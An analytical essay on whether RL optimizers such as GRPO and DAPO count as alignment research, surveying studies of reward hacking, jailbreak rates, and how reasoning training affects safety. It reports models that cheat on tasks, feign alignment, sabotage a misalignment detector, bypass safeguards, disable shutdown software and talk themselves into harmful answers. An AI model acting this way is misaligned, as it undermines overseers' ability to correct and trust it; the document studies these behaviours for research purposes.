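However, an optimizer's neutrality is not enough to exclude it from alignment research. The formula for training a reward model is also neutral, since it fits the choices of careful annotators and of people paid to prefer propaganda equally well. Methods for reading a network's internal states can be used to detect deception or to make a model faster. If neutral tools could never count as alignment research, a large part of the field would be excluded, including most work on reward models. The argument against counting optimizers therefore has to rest on the claim that the hard part of alignment lies in the reward.

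That claim is only partly true. A system can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward, as Ji and colleagues show in their discussion of CoinRun, so how training turns rewards into behaviour also matters.

Experiments at Anthropic illustrate this for language models. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to consider harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. RLHF corrected its behaviour in conversation but not in programming.

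The researchers then changed the training prompt. When it said cheating was allowed, the model still cheated but showed far less of the wider misbehaviour. Strict warnings against cheating made that misbehaviour worse. One suggested explanation is that a model which cheats with permission doesn't learn to connect cheating with deception and sabotage. Here, what the model learned depended on how the task was framed as well as on which responses were rewarded.

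In a later Anthropic experiment, cheating spread less. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues (August 2026) trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. It cheated readily on graded tasks but, much like the ordinary model, refused to help with terrorism or to escape onto the internet. It complied only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view. The two experiments differ in how far cheating spread, but in both the model learned more than the tasks it trained on.

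### Stability and reward hacking

Defenders of optimizer research can build on this by arguing that an optimizer helps determine what a model learns from an imperfect reward, so making training stable and resistant to reward hacking is alignment work.

Greater stability is a weak reason to count a better optimizer as alignment research. When a training run collapses, as GRPO runs did at Alibaba, it produces a model that nobody would release. The collapse wastes money whatever the reward was measuring, and preventing it helps a mathematics model as much as a harmless chatbot.

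Resistance to reward hacking is a much better reason to count an optimizer as alignment research. Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, call reward hacking a fundamental challenge in AI alignment, and preventing it closely fits the intent sense of alignment. The optimizer is also part of the cause of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey from Fudan University, attributes it to the combined effect of a score that compresses a complicated goal, optimization pressure, and the evaluator that assigns the score.

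Some researchers address reward hacking by changing the training method. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, starts from the fact that a proxy for the true goal may be reliable only within a familiar range of behaviour. For example, longer answers may tend to be more helpful among ordinary chatbot answers, but a policy that learns to write ever longer answers will leave the range where that holds. His remedy balances the reward against staying close to reference behaviour, and he reports that it outperformed existing methods in realistic settings.

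Ackermann and colleagues make a similar claim in the title of a 2026 paper, *Gradient regularization mitigates reward hacking*, which *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) cites. Gradient regularization generally means adding a penalty for steep gradients, so that training favours policies whose scores don't change sharply with small adjustments. The full title covers both human feedback and verifiable rewards. If the method works, its main result is that the policy does more of what people intended, so it would be reasonable to call this change to the optimizer alignment research.

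None of the four Chinese papers makes this its main contribution. Even the DAPO paper, which cites reward hacking, deals with it through the reward rather than the optimizer.

The details of GRPO and DAPO can still affect how a policy learns to cheat. Suppose four responses try to fix a bug, and the only one that passes the tests copies a published fix it found on the computer. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and GRPO strongly reinforces the cheating response because it gives extra weight to rare successes. If a problem is too hard for the policy to solve honestly, DAPO's dynamic sampling discards the groups with no cheating response, because every response in them fails, and keeps only groups in which a response cheated.

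This follows from the formulas, and how much it matters depends on how often a model happens to find such tricks. With identical rewards, a model can learn the same trick at different speeds under two optimizers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates of 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3, but the models differ in all of their post-training, so the comparison does not show that GRPO caused the gap.

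### DeepSeek's work on agents that cheat

DeepSeek's response to reward hacking in 2026 is a good test of whether optimizers deserve credit for solving it. In September, DeepSeek disclosed that agents in its production training system had tried to get answers through unintended channels, according to The AZB's *Chinese AI Agents Show Deception and Safety Risks in Tests*, which summarizes a Reuters investigation. Some had tried to forge user requests and bypass safeguards. The same month, DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) reported on a paper from the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, about agents that learn to exploit loopholes instead of solving problems as intended.

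People who follow AI safety in China treated this as part of their subject. Brief #30 of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, from October 2026, lists "how DeepSeek mitigates agentic reward hacking" among its topics, along with ByteDance's new safety department and funding for AI safety.

The AZB says that DeepSeek responded by tightening access controls. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes similar precautions for testing programming agents. DeepSeek restricted the agents' internet access and deleted the Git history, the record of past changes to a program. This history can contain the fix the agent is supposed to write. DeepSeek also deleted stored copies of software packages, where an agent might find the finished code.

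In the example with four responses, deleting the history would probably leave all four with a reward of 0. Every advantage would then be zero, so the policy would learn nothing from the attempt, which is much better than learning to copy. GRPO's formula would stay the same, and the improvement would come entirely from changing the environment, the computer system in which the agent works.

Xiaomi also left the optimizer unchanged, but its approach was broader. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that early experiments showed a tendency toward reward hacking. The team turned those cases into training examples and added them before reinforcement learning began. It also removed leaked solutions from the programming tasks, searched the tasks for loopholes, and kept auditing during training. The search found many exploits that the team had not seen in training and that its earlier clean-up had missed.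 The report calls the added examples "alignment data", so a Chinese developer here applies the word to trying to prevent programming agents from cheating, which doesn't involve human preferences.

Closing loopholes may not be enough for alignment in the intent sense, because an agent that cannot reach the answer key might still use it if it could. Blocking cheats during training at least prevents the model from being rewarded for them, while blocking them only during a test makes the score more accurate but does not change the model.

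*why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek V4 Pro, gives some reason to worry about what remains. Across many models, those that cheated more on agent tasks also tended to invent plausible answers to impossible questions more often, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. A general readiness to bluff could explain both behaviors, and removing leaked solutions one by one would do little to reduce it. According to the study, the correlation might also come from something else the models share, such as their developers' priorities.

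In independent tests of a later DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017, the Beijing group Fangcun AI found that it behaved more safely than earlier V4 models in several tests, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. But the model still disabled software meant to shut it down in 39 percent of tests where it had received a warning, and in 2 percent where it had been explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognize the tests. The results also cannot show which of DeepSeek's changes caused the improvement.

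A survey of alignment research can reasonably include DeepSeek's work on stopping agents from cheating, since it aims to make models solve problems the way people intended. The credit would belong to the people who found and closed the loopholes. Including this work is no reason to add the GRPO paper, because GRPO was the optimizer that had been reinforcing the cheating.

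## What reasoning training does to safety

Two of the tests for whether a paper counts as alignment research depend on results. One is whether the trained model behaves better, and the other is whether its safety has improved more than its capability. Applying these tests to GRPO and DAPO means measuring models that developers have trained to reason and deciding which scores to trust, because many benchmarks labeled safety or alignment mostly measure general ability.

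### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely language models' scores on safety benchmarks correlate with their general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and rescaled them so that every benchmark had the same mean and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most from model to model, and used that sum as each model's capability score. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56. The capability score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation across the 12 benchmarks.

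The team then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If *m* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation without ties is

1 − 6 · Σd² / ( m(m² − 1) )

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in capability and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 in safety, two models' ranks differ by one place. The sum of the squared differences is 2, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/120 = 0.9. A value near 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and a negative value means more capable models tend to be less safe.

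| Benchmark | A high score means that a model… | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | writes answers that a language model grades highly | 0.787 |
| Chatbot Arena | wins people's votes against other models | 0.621 |
| ETHICS | recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists prompts designed to get around its refusals | −0.314 |
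| Sycophancy | does not just repeat the answer a user prefers | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.675 on average, so MT-Bench tracks general capability about as closely as an ordinary capability benchmark does. Ren and colleagues call presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". Because people prefer competent answers, a higher MT-Bench score can still show better alignment in the post-training sense, but it is little evidence of whether safety has improved more than capability.

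ReMax is the most open to this criticism of the four methods, because Li and colleagues supported it with scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. But the correlation between those scores and capability does not prove that ReMax merely made its model more capable. That correlation was measured across different models, whereas Li and colleagues compared one model before and after training, with its size and pretraining fixed. The difference matters a great deal for the Brier score, which Ren and colleagues describe as a measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. The score correlates with accuracy at 0.955 across chat models, but it can measure that match separately from accuracy when researchers compare techniques on a single model. The MT-Bench gain may therefore reflect a real change in how the model answers, but it is not evidence of greater safety.

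The study also came out six months before DeepSeek-R1, and its models are from the generation of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Its sample is small. Even if all 26 models had Chatbot Arena scores, the usual approximation would put the true correlation between about 0.3 and 0.8.

Later work makes results on the benchmarks that do not follow capability harder to interpret. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings on 56 benchmarks. Among benchmarks for the same concept, rankings agreed fairly well for capabilities but much less for safety. For refusal and bias, the correlations were often near zero or negative, so a model that does well on one refusal test may do badly on another. The paper notes that these may still be good tests, because safety can have several dimensions, but no single test can represent safety in general.

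Tests of agents are also hard to interpret because an agent may fail to carry out a harmful task through incompetence. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) points out that *Safetywashing* did not rerun the same agents under matched conditions. The 2026 paper's own audit found almost no correlation across all its models between how rarely they completed harmful tasks and how well they recognized harmless ones. The correlation was unstable in small groups of models, which is a reason to distrust correlations from a handful of systems.

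### DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 started from the same pretrained model, so the differences between them come from post-training. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* includes a safety report that compares them. DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, making 1,120 questions across the two languages. GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek then combined the questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232.

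| Measure | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (higher is better) | 70.0 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (higher is better) | 85.5 | 92.3 |
| Unsafe answers to direct questions | 17.6% | 25.2% |
| Unsafe answers under jailbreaks | 36.4% | 85.9% |

R1 did better on both preference tests and worse on both safety tests. A surveyor could therefore conclude that DeepSeek had made the model better or worse aligned, depending on which pair of tests they relied on.

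The unsafe rates in the table are for the models alone. DeepSeek's own service adds a filter that looks for keywords in a user's message and sends suspicious conversations to DeepSeek-V3 for review. With the filter, R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks was only 4.3 percent, but people who download the model run it without the filter. The filter also seems to have affected the report's wording, because the claim that R1 handles questions about illegal behaviour exceptionally well fits only the filtered results. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9 percent of these questions, the highest rate of any model in the comparison.

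R1's safety score also depends on which part of its response the evaluators judge. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1 without the filter scored 35 percent for safety, compared with 67 percent for V3. When DeepSeek hid R1's reasoning and judged only the final answer, the score rose to 58 percent. Most of the gap therefore came from the reasoning text, which V3 does not produce. DeepSeek adds that R1 did badly on requests for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics. Reproducing lyrics breaks the rules, but it is hardly the kind of danger that concerns people who study alignment in the risk sense.

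Outside evaluators also found R1 easy to misuse. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) describes a test by Cisco's Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania in which R1 blocked none of 50 HarmBench prompts. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's models usually responded safely to direct requests but not to jailbreaks, and rated R1 riskier than V3.

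Comparisons with American models are less informative about the effects of training. NIST, the American standards institute, reports that R1-0528, an updated version of R1, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, while American reference models responded to 8 percent. But these models also differ in other ways, including pretraining data and safety budgets. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found ten times as many unsafe responses from R1 as from OpenAI's o3-mini, but a safeguard rejected 44.8 percent of the prompts, apparently before they reached o3-mini. Since o3-mini is also a reasoning model, the comparison cannot show that reasoning training made R1 less safe.

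One evaluation, *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), found the opposite for jailbreaks. Its 96 jailbreak prompts succeeded 39.6 percent of the time against R1-0528 and 66.7 percent against an updated V3. Its 120 direct requests succeeded at almost equal rates, 30.0 and 30.8 percent. R1's weakness was real but depended on the version and the attack. Both results can be right, because DeepSeek's report tested older versions of both models with different jailbreaks.

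R1's safety may have been weak because the model had little safety training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) calls its responses to harmful requests unsurprising because it had not had extensive safety training. DeepSeek did use a reward for harmlessness, but only near the end of the last stage. If V3 received more or better safety training, that would have made it safer than R1 even if reasoning training did no damage. The problem has outlasted R1. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that low-skill attackers bypassed the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98 to 100 percent of attempts, and that a jailbreak written for its predecessor worked without changes.

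### The same model before and after

Comparing a model with its own starting point removes many of these differences. *DeepSeek-R1* allows one such comparison, because DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to the pretrained model. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions about format, the pretrained model scored 58.6 and R1-Zero scored 46.6. R1, which had later training on instructions, scored 83.3. In this case, training on mathematics and code did not make the model better at following ordinary instructions.

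*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety of models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with that of versions trained to reason, either by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards or by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. On 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets, reinforcement learning lowered the share of harmful answers by an average of 3.2 percentage points across the models, while fine-tuning raised it by about 25. The team concludes that verifiable rewards can improve reasoning without weakening a model's safeguards.

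The results for individual models are less reassuring. This table gives the percentage of harmful answers on the largest dataset, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails:

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | REINFORCE++, mathematics | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, code | 14.3 | 14.9 |
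| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 |

Only the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved. That model had answered most of the harmful prompts before training, so it had few safeguards to lose. The other four reinforcement-learning models got worse, by 2.8 points on average. The rise for the 32-billion-parameter model is too large to be due to chance, though its scores on the four smaller datasets barely changed. It would be fairer to say that reinforcement learning slightly weakened existing safeguards, much less than fine-tuning did.

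Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for expecting little damage. For a given prompt, let ρ(r) be the starting model's probability of a kind of response *r*, and g(r) the chance that such a response earns the reward. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy gives each kind of response a probability proportional to

ρ(r) · exp( g(r)/β )

Safety changes only to the extent that it is correlated with the reward. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 90 percent of the time and complies 10 percent of the time. A mathematics reward gives both responses 0, so both weights are 1 and the proportions stay the same. If a badly designed reward gave 1 for complying and 0 for refusing, with β at 0.5, the weight on complying would be e², or about 7.4. Compliance would rise to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.9), or about 45 percent.

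In this argument, each prompt is separate, but a network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Training it to persist with hard algebra could also make it less likely to refuse, even though nobody rewarded it on a harmful prompt. The argument also depends on a KL penalty, so it does not apply to DAPO, which has none.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found much greater harm. They gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models gave harmful answers 60 to 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 5 percent for the models they were developed from. Some had been trained on worked solutions and others by reinforcement learning alone.

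The two studies disagree sharply about reinforcement learning, and differences in method may partly explain why. Yong and Bach had a judge rate answers from 1 to 5 and set the threshold for a successful attack at 2, so a mildly harmful answer could count as a success. The models also came from different projects. If one of the models trained only by reinforcement learning had started from a checkpoint with weak safeguards, or from one that had already learned from another model's reasoning, its score would be poor evidence of what reinforcement learning itself does.

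Yong and Bach's findings about the models' reasoning bear directly on alignment. When asked how to steal credit card details from a shop, one model wrote in its reasoning that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and it occurred in 20 to 60 percent of the successful attacks. When they asked the reasoning models whether the requests were safe, the models correctly answered "unsafe" at least 95 percent of the time.

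These models could recognize the danger in a request and still helped. In the intent sense, that is much closer to misalignment than to the incompetence of a model that misreads the request. Measurements of the models' internal activity supported this reading. In s1.1-7B, reasoning training had strengthened a pattern associated with compliance, and the sentences that supplied an innocent explanation weakened a pattern associated with seeing the request as harmful.

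### Optimizer, reward and data

Safeguards can weaken without GRPO or any other reinforcement-learning method, since supervised fine-tuning did the most damage in the study by Cho and colleagues. They can also weaken without harmful training material. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies this weakening by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 reasoning examples. A keyword search flagged only 146 of the examples, nearly all chemistry or science problems that mention the poison ricin.

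The clearest sign that the reward and data matter comes from OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers released copies from each stage of training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested twelve of these copies, each with seven billion parameters. On a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0 percent of harmful requests. Five other copies had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, each on different tasks:

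| Training tasks | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | 10.3% |
| A mixture | 20.2% |
| Code | 25.7% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% |
| General conversation | 55.7% |

The five copies started from the same pretrained model, but their rates span 45 points. Training on mathematics made little difference to safety on this benchmark and raised the unsafe rate from 35.4 to 39.2 percent on a second one. Latif and colleagues warn against treating these results as causal, since the copies differ in both data and objective. Still, any of these rates would be hard to predict from the optimizer's name.

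The released chat models went through more training stages, and their safety did not improve steadily. Supervised fine-tuning brought the ordinary chat version's unsafe rate down to 3.0 percent. The next stage was direct preference optimization, a common alignment method that trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. This stage has the best claim to the name "alignment", but it made both the ordinary and reasoning versions less safe on this test. Reinforcement learning then lowered the unsafe rate to 3.9 percent for the ordinary version and 7.6 percent for the reasoning version.

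### When reasoning helps

A model that writes out its reasoning has more opportunity to notice that a request is dangerous, so one might expect reasoning to improve safety. Some models have a switch that turns reasoning on or off, which lets researchers test the idea without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues did this with four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. Turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rate in each case:

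| Parameters | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The difference was statistically significant in all but the largest model. With DeepSeek-V3.1, however, *FlagEval Findings Report* found that reasoning reduced the success rate of its 96 jailbreaks from 34.4 to 25.0 percent (33 prompts to 24), though the sample is small. In a stronger example from the same report, only 2.1 percent of the jailbreaks worked on Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft reasoning model, fewer than on any of the DeepSeek models.

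In DeepSeek's safety report, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 also had the lowest unsafe rate under jailbreaks of any model tested without DeepSeek's filter, at 12.1 percent. But it refused 79.8 percent of those prompts, and OpenAI's own filters may have contributed. These results show that a model can learn to reason without becoming unsafe. They fit the view that reasoning helps when developers also train the model to apply safety rules while it reasons.

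*AlphaAlign* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to assess whether a request is safe before answering it. One part of the reward checks the answer against a label that marks the request as harmful or harmless, and another compares the helpfulness of the answers in a group. The first part is verifiable in the same way as a reward based on an answer key, except that the labels are judgements about harm. Rule-based rewards are therefore not limited to capability research.

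*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) makes a related case for rewarding particular steps in a model's reasoning about safety. It compares its approach with PPO, GRPO and two other standard methods, and reports its largest advantage over them in the safety of the reasoning itself. It attributes this advantage to checkable reasoning targets and its selection of training examples, so it too credits the improvement mainly to factors other than the optimizer.

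### What safety tuning costs

If reasoning training weakens safeguards, developers can add safety training afterwards, but this may make the model worse at reasoning. Huang and colleagues called this effect the "safety tax" in the title of a 2025 paper. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same effect in s1.1-7B, where ordinary fine-tuning on each of three safety datasets made the model safer but reduced its reasoning scores.

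How much reasoning ability a model loses in safety training depends on the training examples. With larger amounts of ordinary safety data, the model moved further from its original way of writing and reasoned worse. The researchers therefore revised the examples to resemble what the model would write itself. With one dataset, the revised examples reduced harmful answers on BeaverTails to 4.8 percent, compared with 17.1 percent for the originals, and the model kept its ability to reason. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trained reasoning models on refusals the models had generated themselves. Their average rate of harmful answers was 4.5 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for an existing method that used the same prompts, and they also kept their ability to reason.

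Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training of s1.1-7B. The resulting model refused more than 95 percent of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. If 50 examples can undo most of the harm that reasoning training does to safety, that harm more plausibly comes from missing safety data than from a permanent conflict between reasoning and safety.

But a high refusal rate can be misleading. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) presents safety-tuned versions of the smaller R1 models and illustrates the improvement with the question "What are ways of executing a person?" The original model listed methods that states have used, while the tuned one refused to answer. Someone writing about the death penalty might reasonably prefer the first response. DeepSeek's evaluation handles such cases better because it ranks a refusal above an unsafe answer but below a safe, informative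 one.

The safety tax also exposes a flaw in the formula for relative advance, ΔS − *b* · ΔC. With *b* at 0.6, a method that adds 20 points of safety and leaves capability unchanged has an unexplained gain of 20. If it also lowers capability by 10 points, its unexplained gain rises to 20 + 6 = 26. A method therefore scores higher for reducing capability, so a surveyor should use the formula only when capability has not fallen.

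### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

Training on benign mathematics problems is a mild case, because the reward measures what the developers want. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) publicly released a simple training environment and used it to independently reproduce Anthropic's finding that a model that learns to cheat can also misbehave in other ways. The study trained four or five models in each condition, so one unusual run is less likely to have produced the effect.

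Misbehaviour spread less when the team told the model that cheating was allowed, as Anthropic had done, or removed the opportunities to cheat. Neither change required a new optimizer. The team also tried fine-tuning the model on invented documents meant to give it a protective belief. The model seemed to absorb the belief, but learning to cheat still made it more misaligned.

### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

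It remains unclear whether GRPO or DAPO affects safety differently from PPO or ReMax. Cho and colleagues compared GRPO with REINFORCE++, a modern version of REINFORCE, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They describe the difference as slight, which is true of their harmfulness score. On BeaverTails, that score, which runs from 0 to 4, was 2.86 after GRPO and 2.76 after REINFORCE++. But on their other measure, a classifier that labels answers as harmful or harmless, the results were 52.6 and 38.0 percent, a gap of almost 15 points. Another project had trained the GRPO model, so the optimizer was probably not the only difference.

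Latif and colleagues restored safeguards in VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, using evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well. They state that they have no comparison with GRPO that isolates the effect of the optimizer.

A clean experiment would begin with one model that already refuses harmful requests reliably, so that any loss of safeguards could be detected. Researchers would train copies of it with PPO, ReMax, GRPO and DAPO, using the same problems, answer-checking reward and limit on response length. They would repeat each run several times and compare the copies at equal accuracy in mathematics rather than after equal numbers of steps, because a faster optimizer would change its model more in the same number of steps.

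DAPO needs additional runs because it changes several things at once. One run should restore the KL penalty to test whether it protects refusals. Another could fine-tune the starting model on its own correct solutions to the same problems, to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of its data. Further runs would keep GRPO and change only the reward, or only add 50 safety examples.

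Every copy would have to take the same evaluation, with no external filter and one judge that scores the reasoning and the final answer separately. The evaluation should include direct requests, jailbreaks, and harmless questions that sound dangerous, so that a model could not look safe by refusing everything. If the rate of unsafe answers were the same across optimizers but varied with the reward or data, a survey of safety results could ignore the choice of optimizer. If the DAPO copies gave more unsafe answers until the KL penalty was restored, the penalty would matter for safety.

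## How surveys of research decide what to include

People who compile surveys of research cannot test a model's safety for every paper, so they write a rule for what to include and apply it to hundreds or thousands of papers, usually after reading only the title and abstract. A paper about an optimizer can meet one survey's rule and fail another's, so readers need to know the rule to interpret a survey's total.

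Five surveys of AI research each cover a different set of papers. Concordia AI counts Chinese papers on frontier AI safety and explained its method in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project, counts AI safety articles worldwide. A tracker published in 2026 labels every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. The other two surveys cover Western institutions. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed work published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared those three companies, plus Meta and Microsoft, with six American universities.

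| Scheme | Source of papers | Period | Safety papers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Papers and preprints with a substantial Chinese contribution | April 2023 to December 2024 | About 7 a month in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024 |
| ETO | English-language articles in a large academic database | 2019 to 2024 | 6,772 with a Chinese institution, 11,829 with an American one |
| Conference tracker | Accepted papers at three conferences | 2019 to 2026 | 2,328 of 55,794 |
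| Delaney and colleagues | Company websites and a preprint server | January 2022 to July 2024 | 80 |
| Strauss and colleagues | An academic database and two company websites | January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 of 9,439 |

In May 2024, Concordia AI reported a rate of nearly 15 papers a month for the previous six months, up from 6 a month in the seven months before that. The rates in the table come from its review at the end of that year. Concordia AI released a newer edition in July 2026, but the figures used here stop before DeepSeek-R1 made GRPO popular.

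The schemes produce very different counts even for the same country. ETO counts an average of 94 Chinese articles a month over six years, about five times Concordia AI's monthly rate for 2024.

### Which papers can enter a count

DAPO appeared in March 2025, too late to be counted in the totals from Concordia AI, ETO, and Delaney and colleagues. Most papers that modify GRPO are missing for the same reason, so these totals are little evidence of how their compilers would treat later reasoning methods.

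The two Western schemes leave out all four methods because of who wrote the papers. Delaney and colleagues include a paper only if one of the three companies published it on its website or employed its first author. Strauss and colleagues require at least one author from their eleven institutions. These limits suit their purposes, because Delaney and colleagues wanted to help funders avoid paying for research that companies already do, and Strauss and colleagues wanted to find out which risks of deployed products the companies neglect. Their rules are still useful for comparing how other compilers classify work on preference training.

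The conference tracker can include RRHF and DAPO, which NeurIPS accepted, and ReMax, which ICML accepted. It cannot include GRPO, which DAPO, GSPO and many other methods build on, because Shao and colleagues released it only as a preprint, not because of its subject. The tracker's compilers acknowledge that they undercount preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts. This affects any company that announces its methods in technical reports instead of submitting them to conferences.

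Relying on conferences can also change the year a paper is counted in. Concordia AI includes preprints, so ReMax would fall under 2023 in its data but under 2024 in the tracker's, since ICML published it that year.

Concordia AI also selects papers by the kind of model they study. Its dataset covers papers on large models and on AI models for scientific research. Concordia AI counts GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as "frontier" models, but not GPT-3. It also counts specialized systems if they are dangerous, such as models for bioengineering. The compilers chose this rule to get a clearly defined dataset that they could be confident in, but they admit that it leaves out many safety papers on smaller models. Interpretability, for example, makes up a small share of the dataset partly because researchers often study it in small models.

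ETO's total leaves out articles published only in Chinese, and its database lacks the authors' countries for some articles. Both gaps could lower the Chinese total, but neither affects the four papers, which are all in English and list their authors' institutions.

A paper with authors at more than one organization can also count more than once. ETO credits an article in full to every organization with an author on it, so RRHF would add one article to Alibaba's total and one to Tsinghua's, but only one to China's. Strauss and colleagues divide each paper among institutions by their share of its authors, so a paper with three authors at Tsinghua and seven at ByteDance would count as 0.3 of a paper for Tsinghua and 0.7 for ByteDance. This reduces their total from 1,178 papers to 693, because the rest of the credit goes to institutions outside the study.

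### What each definition covers

Concordia AI defines alignment as controlling the propensities of AI systems and making their actions beneficial to society. A propensity is what a system tends to do, rather than what it can do. This definition seems to include preference training and exclude mathematical training, but all reinforcement learning literally changes a model's propensities, because it changes how likely the model is to give certain responses. Shao and colleagues concluded that GRPO mostly made their model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. The requirement that actions benefit society is a better reason to exclude GRPO, though one could argue that correct answers do too.

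The papers Concordia AI discusses under alignment show how it applies the definition. *The State of AI Safety in China* notes that alignment work had moved beyond improvements to RLHF to topics such as multi-agent systems. This implies that Concordia AI regarded improvements to RLHF as alignment work, even if it found the newer topics more interesting. At the end of 2024, it still gave RLHF as its example of "safety alignment" and expected many more papers on the subject.

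One of the papers on agents, from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, which later helped develop DAPO, argues for aligning agents with human intentions, the dynamics of their environment, and limits on time and money. An agent that handles its environment better and stays within those limits is largely a more capable agent. Concordia AI therefore includes some work that it would exclude if it strictly separated propensities from abilities.

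ETO defines AI safety research as work on ensuring that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. Under its guidance for annotators, work on accuracy or efficiency in general, such as a new variant of gradient descent, probably doesn't count. GRPO closely parallels that example because it is a replacement for PPO that needs less computation. The definition could still be read to cover GRPO, since the intended function of a mathematics model is to get the right answer, but the guidance makes that reading difficult to defend.

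The same guidance lists alignment with human values and intentions among the topics that normally count, along with research on specifying rewards. A method such as ReMax therefore fits both a topic that ETO includes and one that it excludes. Papers that rely on benchmark gains as critical evidence of their value are also less likely to qualify, which counts against ReMax.

The instruction about benchmarks is a rough guide at best. It would help annotators exclude a paper like *DAPO*, which measures success by a score on a mathematics competition. But researchers who train a model to refuse harmful requests also need a benchmark to show that the training worked. ETO says only that papers that measure success by a benchmark are "less likely" to meet the definition, so annotators still have to check what the benchmark measures.

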